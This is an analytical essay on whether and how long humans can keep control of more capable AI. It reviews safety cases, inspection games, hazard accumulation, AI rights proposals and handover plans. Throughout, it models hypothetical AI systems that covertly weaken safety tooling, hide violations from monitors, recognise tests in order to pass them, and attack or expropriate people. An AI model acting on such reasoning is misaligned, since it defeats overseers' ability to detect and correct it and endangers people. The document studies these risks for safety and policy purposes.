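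The plan also depends on the helpers being trustworthy. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examine Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't do severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. They warn of a circularity, because Google DeepMind uses AI to build, test and interpret the safety systems that are supposed to constrain AI. A model with hidden aims could slightly weaken those systems during its ordinary work, and a more capable successor might exploit the weakness months or years later.

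Barrett and colleagues describe a second way human control could weaken, even if the model has no hidden aims. As a model proves reliable, staff give it more of the work and check it less, until they know too little to recognise that something has gone wrong. The reviewers consider this highly plausible without strong oversight. They rate the plausibility of a model deliberately weakening control as low to moderate, but rising. These ratings are judgements based mainly on published material, and the reviewers don't report that either thing has happened.

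As in EleutherAI's model, much depends on how much of the helpers' labour is uncooperative, so people would want evidence about the helpers that the helpers didn't produce.

Suppose a new monitor, built by AI, reports violations in 0.5% of tasks, where the old one reported 1%. Either the systems are behaving better or the new monitor is half as sensitive. People could find out which by planting 100 violations that the AI builder doesn't know about and counting how many the monitor catches. This works if they can think of the right violations to plant, which gets harder as systems work in less familiar ways.

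The same difficulty affects automated alignment research, in which AI systems look for better ways to align other AI systems. If a system proposes a safeguard against a known kind of failure, people can test the safeguard by causing that failure on purpose. This method doesn't work for a claim that a new system has no hidden aims, because people don't have a list of such aims to try.

OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol is a bad sign, though a comparison of two models doesn't establish a trend. In the off-switch game, people who see less of what the system is doing will judge it less well, which lowers r, the rate at which they judge correctly. Meanwhile, the system's growing ability raises p, its confidence that its action is right. If r fell from 95% to 85%, the robot would stop deferring at 85% confidence instead of 95%.

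### Stability for a million years

If developers could solve these problems, control might last much longer than any human institution has. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) could keep an institution's goals stable for millions of years or longer. The goals of human institutions change because members die and their successors interpret the rules differently. AI systems don't age, and an institution could store digital copies of its goals in many places and check its AI staff against them.

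Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its goals, and each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year. Once a year it compares the copies and restores them all to the majority version. The majority is wrong only if at least five copies fail in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of that is about one in 80 million, and the goals have about a 99% chance of lasting a million years. The institution has to do this upkeep every year, but the amount needn't grow, so the exhaustion claim can't be true as a general principle.

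However, comparing the copies preserves whatever the institution put into them at the start. If all nine had the same flaw, the majority would preserve that too, and AI staff who only appeared to share the institution's goals could preserve their own. So the argument works only if somebody has already solved alignment. Even then, an institution that nobody could change wouldn't be under human control, however good its goals were. To keep people in control, it would have to preserve their power to revise its other goals.

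Gans's model, which earlier gave conditions for an AI to take everything from people, offers some hope if alignment is too hard even for AI. Suppose an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it could get more resources by building a second AI that specialised in acquiring power. The second AI might keep the resources for itself, so the first would have the same control problem that people have with AI. Gans shows that the first AI may therefore choose not to build the second.

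An AI has less reason to hold back from building a successor as the potential gain grows. If a loyal successor would double the AI's resources and a disloyal one would take everything, the AI should hold back if it thinks the chance of disloyalty is above 50%. If a loyal successor would multiply its resources by ten, it should hold back only above 90%. It would not have this worry if it could reliably copy its own aims into the successor, or if it could get what it wanted by running more copies of itself. The worst case for people is that an AI learns to align its successors with itself while people still don't know how to align it with them.

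## When is control worth its cost, and for how long?

Even if people can keep a more capable system under control, they may at some point decide that it isn't worth the expense. Oversight is worth paying for as long as it prevents losses larger than its running cost. To work out how long that is, people need to know how effectively checking deters or prevents violations, how the yearly risks add up, and what a lower risk is worth.

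### How often to check

An inspection game models one player who would rather not pay for checks and another who would rather break the rules if nobody checks. For decades, researchers used these games mainly to study arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union.

In a version for AI, overseers lose *c* if they check an action and *L* if a violation goes undetected. A check detects a violation with probability *d*, and detection averts the loss of *L*. The system gains *g* from an undetected violation and loses *p* if it is caught.

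As noted earlier, constant checking and constant compliance don't form an equilibrium when checks cost money. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides instead act at random, each at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. When violations occur at a rate v, a check saves vdL on average, which equals its cost when

v = c / (dL).

When the overseers check a share q of actions, the system's gains and losses from violating balance at

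q = g / (d(g + p)).

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give formulas of the same form for crime and policing.

Suppose a check costs 1, an undetected violation costs 100, a check detects half of violations, and the penalty for a detected violation is four times the gain from an undetected one. The system then violates 2% of the time and the overseers check 40% of the time. The overseers lose an average of 2 per action, 0.4 from checks and 1.6 from undetected violations.

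Harsher penalties don't reduce violations in this game. If the penalty rises to nine times the gain, the overseers can halve how often they check, to 20%, but the system still violates 2% of the time. Kolokoltsov and colleagues trace this result to work by Tsebelis on criminal justice. They also cite a later study, based mainly on British evidence, which found that more severe punishment makes enforcement less likely. Lowering the cost of a check from 1 to 0.1, by contrast, would cut the violation rate to 0.2%.

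### Where checking breaks down

Checking can stop working in two ways. It no longer pays when *c* exceeds dL, because a check would then cost more than it saved even if every action were a violation. In the example, this happens if a check costs more than 50, or if it detects less than 1% of violations. Before that, checking can stop deterring. Even constant checks leave violations profitable when *d* falls below

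g / (g + p),

which is 20% here.

A more capable system would probably be better at hiding violations, which would lower *d*. With the other figures unchanged, the results are:

| Violations that a check detects | Actions that are violations | Actions checked | Overseers' average loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 40% | 2 |
| 25% | 4% | 80% | 4 |
| 21% | 4.8% | 95% | 4.8 |
| 19% | 100% | 100% | 82 |
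| 0.5% | 100% | 0% | 100 |

As detection falls, the overseers' losses rise slowly until the detection rate reaches 20%, then jump about seventeenfold. A steady decline in detection could therefore lead to a sudden failure with little warning. Below 20%, the overseers would do better to stop using the system for this work, unless they could find a harsher penalty. At a detection rate of 10%, the penalty would have to exceed nine times the gain.

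### Would the two sides settle down?

The result in which both sides randomise is an equilibrium in the game-theory sense, but it may not be stable. If violations become rare, overseers check less. Violations then rise, overseers check more, and the cycle can repeat.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find that the players are generally not drawn towards the equilibrium. In their version, one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. They added a program that adjusts both models' rewards as they learn. On programming problems, this reduced hallucinations (confident wrong answers) by as much as 52% relative to the best alternative they tried. However, they used a small language model, and wrong answers to programming problems are fairly easy to count. Overseers would find it harder to adjust the rewards correctly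 if they couldn't count the violations they had missed.

Overseers can avoid much of this by committing to a rate of checking. If the system knows they will check 41% of actions whatever happens, it has nothing to gain from violations, and the overseers' average loss falls from 2 to 0.41. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. This commitment is hard to keep without something like a law, because overseers are tempted to cut checks that find nothing.

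Commitment also fails if the checks run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections and an opponent who can count them. Suppose overseers can check only once in two months, the check is certain to detect a violation that month, and the penalty is again four times the gain. Their best plan is to use the check in the first month with a probability of one in six. If they use it then, the system can safely violate in the second month. In this model, commitment deters violations only while inspections remain, so overseers would have to keep renewing their supply of checks for as long as the system ran.

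The system might also act first. Leshem's *Commitment versus Flexibility* considers cases in which the enforcer chooses a response after seeing the offence. An AI system that had exceeded its authority might be running services that people couldn't do without. The overseers might then decide that carrying out their threat would do more harm than tolerating the violation, and the threat wouldn't deter a system that foresaw this.

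### Systems that are willing, or don't mind

An aligned system complies whether or not it is checked, so checks on it deter nothing. But suppose overseers think there is a small chance that a system is misaligned and would violate at every opportunity. With the original figures, a check is worthwhile only if that chance is above 2%, so overseers who were 99% sure the system was aligned could stop checking. If the loss from an undetected violation were a million instead of 100, they could stop only if the chance were below one in 500,000. Overseers could therefore stop checking routine work long before they stopped checking actions that could end human control. Once they stopped, they would need some other source of evidence about the system, since checks are one way to find out whether it is aligned.

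Other systems might be misaligned but indifferent to the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" to do something only when training makes that behaviour more likely, and they don't assume that the model thinks about rewards. If a system is indifferent to the penalty, *p* is zero, and checks deter it only if they catch every violation. Checks can still prevent harm by blocking the violations they catch, but overseers then have to check every action that matters.

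A chance to take control permanently would have much the same effect, because the gain could be far larger than any penalty. If the gain were 99 times the penalty, constant checks would deter the system only if they caught at least 99% of attempts.

### How yearly risks add up

Overseers can make violations rare, but a small risk of permanent loss still accumulates. Let H be the sum of the hazard rates over all the years so far. The chance that people still have control is

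S = e^(−H).

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this formula to the survival of civilisation. Civilisation has some chance of lasting for ever only if H stays below a fixed limit, however many years pass.

At a constant 1% a year, H reaches 1 after a century, which is where the earlier figure of 37% comes from. Over a thousand years, the chance that control lasts falls to about one in 20,000. But suppose the rate is 1% a year for the first decade and then halves every decade. The first decade adds 0.1 to H, the next 0.05, then 0.025, and the total never exceeds 0.2. Control then has about an 82% chance of lasting for ever, although the risk is never zero in any year. (If the rate fell smoothly instead of in steps, the chance would be about 87%.)

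Half of the total risk in this example comes in the first ten years, so early mistakes matter most. Either starting at 2% instead of 1% or halving the rate every twenty years instead of every ten would reduce the chance of keeping control for ever from 82% to 67%. If the rate stopped falling once it reached 0.1%, people would be certain to lose control eventually, after about another thousand years on average.

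If the yearly risk of losing control falls too slowly, loss is also certain eventually, but this may not matter in practice. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on. These risks add up without limit, so control is eventually lost. Yet it has about a 95% chance of lasting a century, and that chance wouldn't fall to 50% for roughly 10³⁰ years.

### What a lower hazard is worth

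If people would lose V by losing control, lowering the hazard rate by Δh for a year is worth up to

Δh × V.

US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Suppose, as a worst case, that losing control would kill everyone. The United States produces about $85,000 per person each year, so spending 1% of that on control would cost $850 per person. That would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of dying that year by at least $850 / $10 million, or about one in 12,000. If loss of control had only a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and did no other harm, the spending would have to lower the chance of losing control that year by ten times as much, or about one in 1,200.

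People also have more reason to keep control this year if they expect to be good at keeping it later. *Summary: High risk, low reward* reviews an argument that reducing risk now is less valuable when future risk is high, because people are likely to lose what they save. If the risk of losing control is a constant 1% a year, control lasts 100 years on average, so avoiding a 0.1% risk of losing it this year adds about a tenth of a year to the expected total. If the risk is a constant 0.1% a year, avoiding the same risk this year adds about a year.

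### Jones's estimate

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this reasoning to the risk that AI causes human extinction. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. But if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

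Jones then builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. His main assumptions are:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes once, in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the part that can be removed.
- People care only about their own lives, not about later generations.

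With these values, he finds that people should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. They should spend 8.3% if the initial risk were 0.5%, and 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk could be removed. When he ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions, the average recommendation was 8.1% of output. In a third of the runs, the best amount was zero because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

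These figures look much too high for Jones's assumptions. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. Cutting the risk of death from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count only one year of spending against the benefit, though people would have to spend that amount every year for ten years. If this were corrected, the first dollar spent would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and people should spend nothing under Jones's main assumptions.

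The answer changes again if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety. The result also depends on his guess about effectiveness. Removing half of a 1% risk is worth $50,000 per person, so people should certainly pay for any measure that did so for $5,000 each. Jones's broader argument is that a purely selfish society could have good reason to spend a lot on reducing the risk. That argument doesn't depend on the faulty sum, but it does require spending to be effective enough, and nobody has measured how effective spending on AI oversight is. A newspaper article in DT Next puts present spending at 0.03% of what Jones thinks could be justified, so spending might be too low even if his figure is ten times too high.

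Control can also lead to deaths if it delays AI systems that would cure diseases. In a set of slides on whether to develop AI at all, Jones (2025) considers a one-time risk of extinction in exchange for much faster economic growth. People for whom extra consumption loses its value slowly would accept a 33% risk, whereas more cautious people would accept 2% or less. But if AI would also halve mortality, even very cautious people would accept about 25%, because it makes no difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them. This is a reason for people who care only about their own lives to oppose slow forms of control, but a much weaker one for anyone who cares about later generations, because those generations would lose everything in an extinction and little from a delay.

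### Does a richer society buy more safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what happens as growth makes technology more dangerous and people richer at the same time. Their model covers any permanent catastrophe that technology might cause, and the same reasoning would apply to a permanent loss of control. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and let x be the share that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to

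A^α x^β,

so better technology raises the risk and sacrifice lowers it.

Suppose A doubles and people put all the extra output into safety, so that consumption stays the same and x halves. If α is 1 and β is 2, the better technology doubles the hazard but halving x divides it by four, so overall the hazard halves. If α were larger than β, the hazard would rise even with all growth put into safety, and catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell towards zero. This is a precise version of the exhaustion claim, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude it by assuming that β is larger than α. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in an early draft that eventual catastrophe might be unavoidable under some conditions.

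If β is larger than α, people who weigh consumption against safety may produce a hazard that first rises and then falls. While they are poor, they value extra consumption highly and accept the danger. As they get richer, they have more to lose and value extra consumption less, so they give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists find in pollution. Civilisation has a chance of lasting forever only if each doubling of consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by more than half.

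In the main simulation, technology improves by 2% a year, the hazard today is about 0.1%, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving for ever. In the long run, the share of output that people consume falls by 1.2% a year, so nearly all output eventually goes to safety. Yet consumption grows by 0.8% a year, because total output grows faster than the share shrinks. Spending an ever-larger share on safety therefore needn't make people poorer, which weakens the argument that control must become unaffordable as its cost rises. But the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

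Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that faster growth can make long-term survival more likely, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and get rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the abstract of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high.

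Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of having a technology from the risk of developing it. If each new system carries a fixed risk when developers first run it, running the same series of systems sooner doesn't change the total risk. If haste makes each system more dangerous, going faster raises the total, though richer people might offset this by spending more on safety. Much of the risk of losing control of AI seems to come from new systems that nobody yet understands, so the case for acceleration is weaker for AI.

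Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that a single planner trades off consumption and safety optimally for the whole society. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, objects that states may fund dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people who expect today's dangers to pass have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. Their model describes a way the hazard could fall but doesn't provide evidence that it will.

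### Stopping too soon

Those who pay for control usually bear only part of the loss if it fails. This is true of countries as well as developers competing with each other. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counted only American lives would ignore about 96% of the deaths in a global catastrophe. It could rationally refuse to pay for a measure whose benefits to the world far exceed its cost. Jones concludes that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly wasteful, meaning that some change could make everyone better off. He suggests funding safety research with a tax on the chips that AI systems run on.

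Later generations have even less influence, because they can't vote or offer to share the expense. A planner who discounts the future by 2% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, weighs a loss a century from now about a seventh as heavily as the same loss today. In Jones's model, counting one future generation as large as the present one raises recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. A government could borrow some of the money, so that the people who benefit later help to pay.

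These differences also affect how long control lasts. Suppose overseeing one type of AI system costs 1 a year and at first prevents an expected loss of 64 a year worldwide. As the system proves reliable, the loss prevented halves every decade. For the world as a whole, oversight is worth its cost for 60 years. A country that bears a sixteenth of the loss would stop after 20 years, and a developer that bears a hundredth would never start.

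## What are the alternatives to enforcing control for ever?

If the people who pay for oversight are likely to stop too soon, they might be safer with an arrangement that doesn't require them to pay for ever. Writers have proposed four alternatives: people could trade with AI systems under law, count on a stronger system to treat them tolerably because doing so serves its own interests, keep control only until they can trust AI systems to take over, or refuse to build systems more capable than themselves.

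### Why both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings. Salib and Goldstein compare them to companies, which already have these rights although they aren't people.

They begin with a game between people and an AI whose aims differ from theirs. Under present law the AI is its developer's property, so the developer can delete or retrain it at will, with the police and courts on the developer's side. Each party can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, so much of what people usually mean by control counts as an attack. An attack by the AI means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. The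 AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This result depends only on the order of these payoffs. In particular, it assumes that striking first is much better than being the victim.

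Threats of punishment don't work on an AI that already expects people to delete it, because it has nothing more to lose by breaking the law. Only perfect checks would deter it, as in the inspection game with a penalty of zero.

### Why a right not to be harmed isn't enough

An obvious remedy is a law against needlessly deleting or retraining AI systems. People could still make an AI work for them nearly all the time, so their choice is now between exploiting it and leaving it alone:

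| | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The only equilibrium is for people to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey. Both do better this way than in a war, but people are safe only while they keep exploiting the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it would gain by attacking them.

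The result is also fragile, because no version of the right works if a one-sided attack in the first table brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. Attacking is still the best choice for both sides, but the law now has to transfer more than 1,000 to the AI to keep it obedient. That leaves people with less than 3,000, so they would rather leave the AI alone, and then it attacks.

The AI would also have little reason to believe that the right would last. People would lose whatever the AI gained from it, so they would always be tempted to repeal the law. They would be even more tempted if they expected the AI to grow stronger, because they might not be able to win later.

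### How contracts change the game

People and an AI could sign a contract not to destroy each other, but after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If either side broke the agreement, a judge could make it pay.

Salib and Goldstein suppose that each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. An attack ends all trade, so the attacker gives up everything it could have earned later. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 that an attack would have brought:

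| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000 each |

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since neither side wants to be caught trading while the other attacks. How much trust they need depends on how much the trade is worth. If its total value to each side is W, trading is better as long as the chance that the other side will trade is above

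1,000 / (W − 4,000).

Each side has to be about 91% sure that the other will cooperate when W is 5,100, but only about 17% sure when W is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while people could still exploit the systems instead, because giving up that profit would be a believable sign of good faith.

They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the discount per trade is small enough. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a trade every day, a party could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer trade to attack. With a trade every week, the limit is about 3%. Any chance that trade will soon end has the same effect as discounting.

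In their model, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, as if it lost all its earlier earnings. An attacker that kept those earnings would compare the 5,000 only with what it could still earn from trade, so peace would depend even more on how much longer trade would last.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these were all people of similar abilities, and none of them could expect to do without the others permanently.

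### Does any forbidden line create the same contest?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues that an AI with legal rights would have less reason to deceive people, because it could pursue its aims openly. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If it could own property, it could earn money and buy them. Theft or fraud would risk imprisonment or deactivation, during which it would get no paperclips. Barnett accepts that rights wouldn't restrain an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but thinks few AIs would have such aims.

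Byrnes replies that there is nothing special about a rule against owning property. The AI can get some paperclips without property and more with it. It might get even more if it evaded taxes or secretly caused a disaster that killed people and left machines unharmed. Whatever the law forbids, an AI that would gain by doing it will look for ways to do it unnoticed. Byrnes adds that if developers knew how to make AI systems want to obey the law, they could just as well make them content to own nothing.

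Barnett answers that people want different things too, yet mostly live in peace. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that different aims aren't enough to explain war. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a way to divide them that both would prefer to fighting. Rational parties fight when they fail to reach such a bargain, for example because they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other to keep it.

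Salib and Goldstein use the same logic in an example where war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from a war, so both gain from any settlement that gives each of them more.

Byrnes objects that such a settlement can amount to extortion, as different numbers show. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from a war and people only 4%. Both would still prefer peace, but people might have to accept little more than 4%. If the AI could also win while destroying only 1% of resources, no settlement would give people more than about 6%. In Byrnes's extreme case, the AI systems offer people a painless death if they don't resist, and even this is better for both sides than a war. People who gave in to a smaller demand could also expect a larger one soon afterwards.

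Barnett thinks people might still be better off than if nobody had built the systems, because the economy would be so much larger. He has a point, since 5% of an economy a hundred times the size of today's would be five times what people have now. But they would need a way to keep their 5%, and Fearon's argument doesn't provide one.

Byrnes and Barnett also disagree about why people obey the law. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has an innate wish to do what others approve of, which is why a society can find honest police officers, judges and tax inspectors. If nobody cared about norms, the police would themselves need policing. Barnett thinks norms arise mainly because they work, so AI systems in a similar position would adopt similar ones. Another commenter points out that companies and states can be as ruthless as Byrnes expects AI to be, and laws restrain them fairly well. Byrnes answers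 that people still run companies and states, and those people need a planet they can live on.

Byrnes seems to be correct that giving AI systems rights wouldn't end the contest, because Salib and Goldstein would themselves set many limits. They would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their affairs private. They also suggest that the law could forbid the systems to buy weapons or political influence and require them to disclose how they use their computing power. People would have to enforce all these limits against systems that have their own money.

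But Barnett's argument has some merit. Punishment can leave an AI worse off if it owns property and has plans for it, so checks can deter it even if they don't catch every violation. Trade could therefore make control easier to maintain, although it wouldn't replace it, and Barnett regards rights and control as complementary.

### When people have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their model fails if AI systems no longer gain anything from dealing with people. They think this could take a very long time because of comparative advantage, which depends on what a worker gives up by doing a job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour would give up $500 of work to do it, so she gains by hiring a slower accountant who charges $300 for the job. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to look after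 its servers so that it could use its own computing for more valuable work.

This works only if the AI is short of something that people don't need. People can live without AI chips, so an AI short of chips would have reason to hire them. But people need energy to live, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also leaves out the most important option here, which is taking what the other side owns. It shows only that both sides do better with trade than without it if each keeps what it owns. Suppose that human work is worth 20 a year to an AI after wages, and that the land and energy people live on would be worth 50 a year. The AI gains more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but it would gain another 30 a year by getting rid of them, unless a war cost it more than that.

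Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to ensure that AI systems would lose a lot by going to war and that human work stays valuable. People could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. The law could stop AI systems from getting better at jobs that people still do best, and people might improve their own abilities with new technology. These measures might help, but people would have to maintain the deterrent and enforce another prohibition on AI.

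Peace could also break down before human work became worthless. Cooperation in the model requires that the game has no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last one worth making, each would plan to attack at that point. Each would then want to attack slightly before the other, which could push the planned attack earlier and earlier. A gradual and uncertain decline in the value of human work is less dangerous, but it still reduces W.

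The largest risk of granting AIs rights is that one could use its wealth to become strong enough to win a war against people. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, war is practically certain, so at worst rights delay it and make it more destructive. But their argument holds only for the systems they call moderately powerful, which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of winning. If people can still control a system, it has nothing to gain by attacking, and rights aren't needed to keep the peace.

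### The bandit who stays

If people could neither enforce the law nor win a war, they would have to rely on the stronger party's self-interest. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that this could protect them better than one might expect. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's comparison of rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but a stationary bandit does better by taking only part of what people make each year, because people who can keep some of it will keep working.

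Let S be what a superintelligence gets by taking everything this year, and s what it gets in each later year from people who no longer have much reason to produce. Let T be what it gets each year by taxing them instead. If it values next year's income at δ times this year's, it prefers to tax as long as

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose a superintelligence can either take 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, or tax people 40 every year. It chooses the tax if its discount factor, δ, is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be more patient than that, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

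Competition between rulers would have a similar effect. If several equally strong systems each ruled a territory, people could move some of their production to whichever system took the least. A ruler that valued its future income would then take less, although Thompson acknowledges that people might be unable to leave or that the rulers might collude.

People would have some leverage even over a system that had only one chance to rob them. They could produce just enough to live on until it paid them in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. Thompson adapts this idea from a study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If the system could get 12 by buying from people and 10 by looking elsewhere, it would pay in advance as long as it valued later delivery at 83% or more of immediate delivery. He concludes that the very worst outcome occurs only if people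 can neither punish the system nor leave, and the system is impatient.

All this assumes that people produce something the superintelligence can't get more cheaply without them. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage, which again leaves out the value of what people use. Suppose the system could take everything, then run the mines and power stations itself and earn R a year. R then replaces s in the formula. If R is 30, δ has to be at least 0.86. If R is 50, more than the 40 it would get in tax, δ would have to be at least 1.2, but it can't be above 1. Patience then makes things worse for people, because a patient system cares more about the extra income from replacing them.

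Thompson replies that a self-sufficient system would have little reason to steal. It might still do great harm as a side effect, for instance through pollution, but people could pay it to do less harm. He adds that the greater the harm, the more reason people would have to find the money. But they could offer only what they had, and a system that no government could punish might take it without giving anything in return.

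Another reason for hope, according to Barnett, is that a group without power isn't worth attacking. Few people today would gain anything by harming hunter-gatherers, who don't stand in their way. But farmers and settlers took most of the land that hunter-gatherers once used, and people clear forests without any ill will towards the animals in them. Barnett thinks people would do better than animals because they can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. He also suggests that AI systems might adopt a norm against harming the weak, since each could expect to be weaker than its successors. This is possible, but there is no evidence yet that AI systems would reason this way.

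Even if Thompson is right, people would not be in control. He notes that the same logic applies to slavery, where an owner planning for the long term would provide slaves with food, healthcare and education if doing so raised their output. His argument gives some reason to think people might survive losing control, but little reason to give it up.

### Control until a handover

A third proposal is to keep control only until AI systems can be trusted to align their successors. Developers would use controlled systems for alignment research, check the results and eventually hand over the decisions. One comment on *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests paying the systems in the meantime and promising them autonomy once people have verified that the systems can be trusted. Another commenter, who works on AI control, has in mind a period of a couple of years.

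Before handing over, people would need good evidence that:

- the systems share people's aims, and don't behave well only because somebody is watching
- they can align a successor more capable than themselves, and would notice if they had failed
- their aims would stay the same once nobody could take power back from them
- the evidence for all this doesn't come mainly from the systems themselves.

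Tests can't fully settle the third point, because a system under test doesn't yet have that power. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would pass their tests half the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 5%. If it could recognise the tests and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.5%. People would then need another kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to read the system's aims from its internal workings.

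Another alternative is to give misaligned systems a reason to admit that they are misaligned. The commenter who works on control favours offering to pay them, but Barnett doubts that they would believe the offer. He compares it to aliens creating a person in a laboratory, threatening to freeze anyone who admits to disloyalty, and promising to revive and pay that person later. He thinks only legal rights would make the promise believable. The other commenter replies that governments can also repeal laws, so rights would reduce the risk of confessing but not remove it. This commenter also thinks a company would probably respond to an honest confession by training the system not to say such things.

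The best time to hand over control depends on how quickly the evidence improves. Suppose that a handover today has a 20% chance of being a disastrous mistake, that research reduces this chance by a fifth each year, and that people have a 1% chance of losing control in each year they wait. They should wait about seven years. By then the chance of a mistake is about 4%, and the total risk, including the risk of losing control while waiting, is about 11% instead of 20%. But if the chance of losing control were more than about 5% a year, they should hand over at once. If research stopped reducing the chance of a mistake, people would have to choose between a dangerous handover and permanent control.

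A mistake could be irreversible because people would be giving up the means of correcting it. The systems would do the monitoring and build their own successors, and people would gradually lose the skills to check either. A system with the wrong aims would have good reason to stop people from taking back control, and could pass those aims on to its successors.

Developers could reduce the danger by handing over control in stages, beginning with decisions they could easily reverse. For example, they might let AI systems choose research projects long before letting them run the power supply. This would expose incompetent systems and many badly aligned ones, but it would help much less against a system patient enough to behave perfectly until the last stage.

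### Not building the more capable system

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that governments avoid the problem by preventing the development of systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence, while still allowing powerful tools for particular purposes. Governments would enforce this mainly through hard caps on computation, so people would have to control other people instead of AI.

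Policing developers has advantages over controlling a more capable AI system. Developers aren't more capable than the inspectors who watch them, or at least the gap is no wider than in other industries. They also have careers, money and freedom to lose, so penalties can deter them. And inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a hidden aim inside an AI system.

Salib and Goldstein concede that forbidding dangerous systems until alignment improves "might be wise, if feasible", but they see political, geostrategic and practical barriers. A single powerful state could defeat such a ban by refusing to take part, and states have so far agreed to very little.

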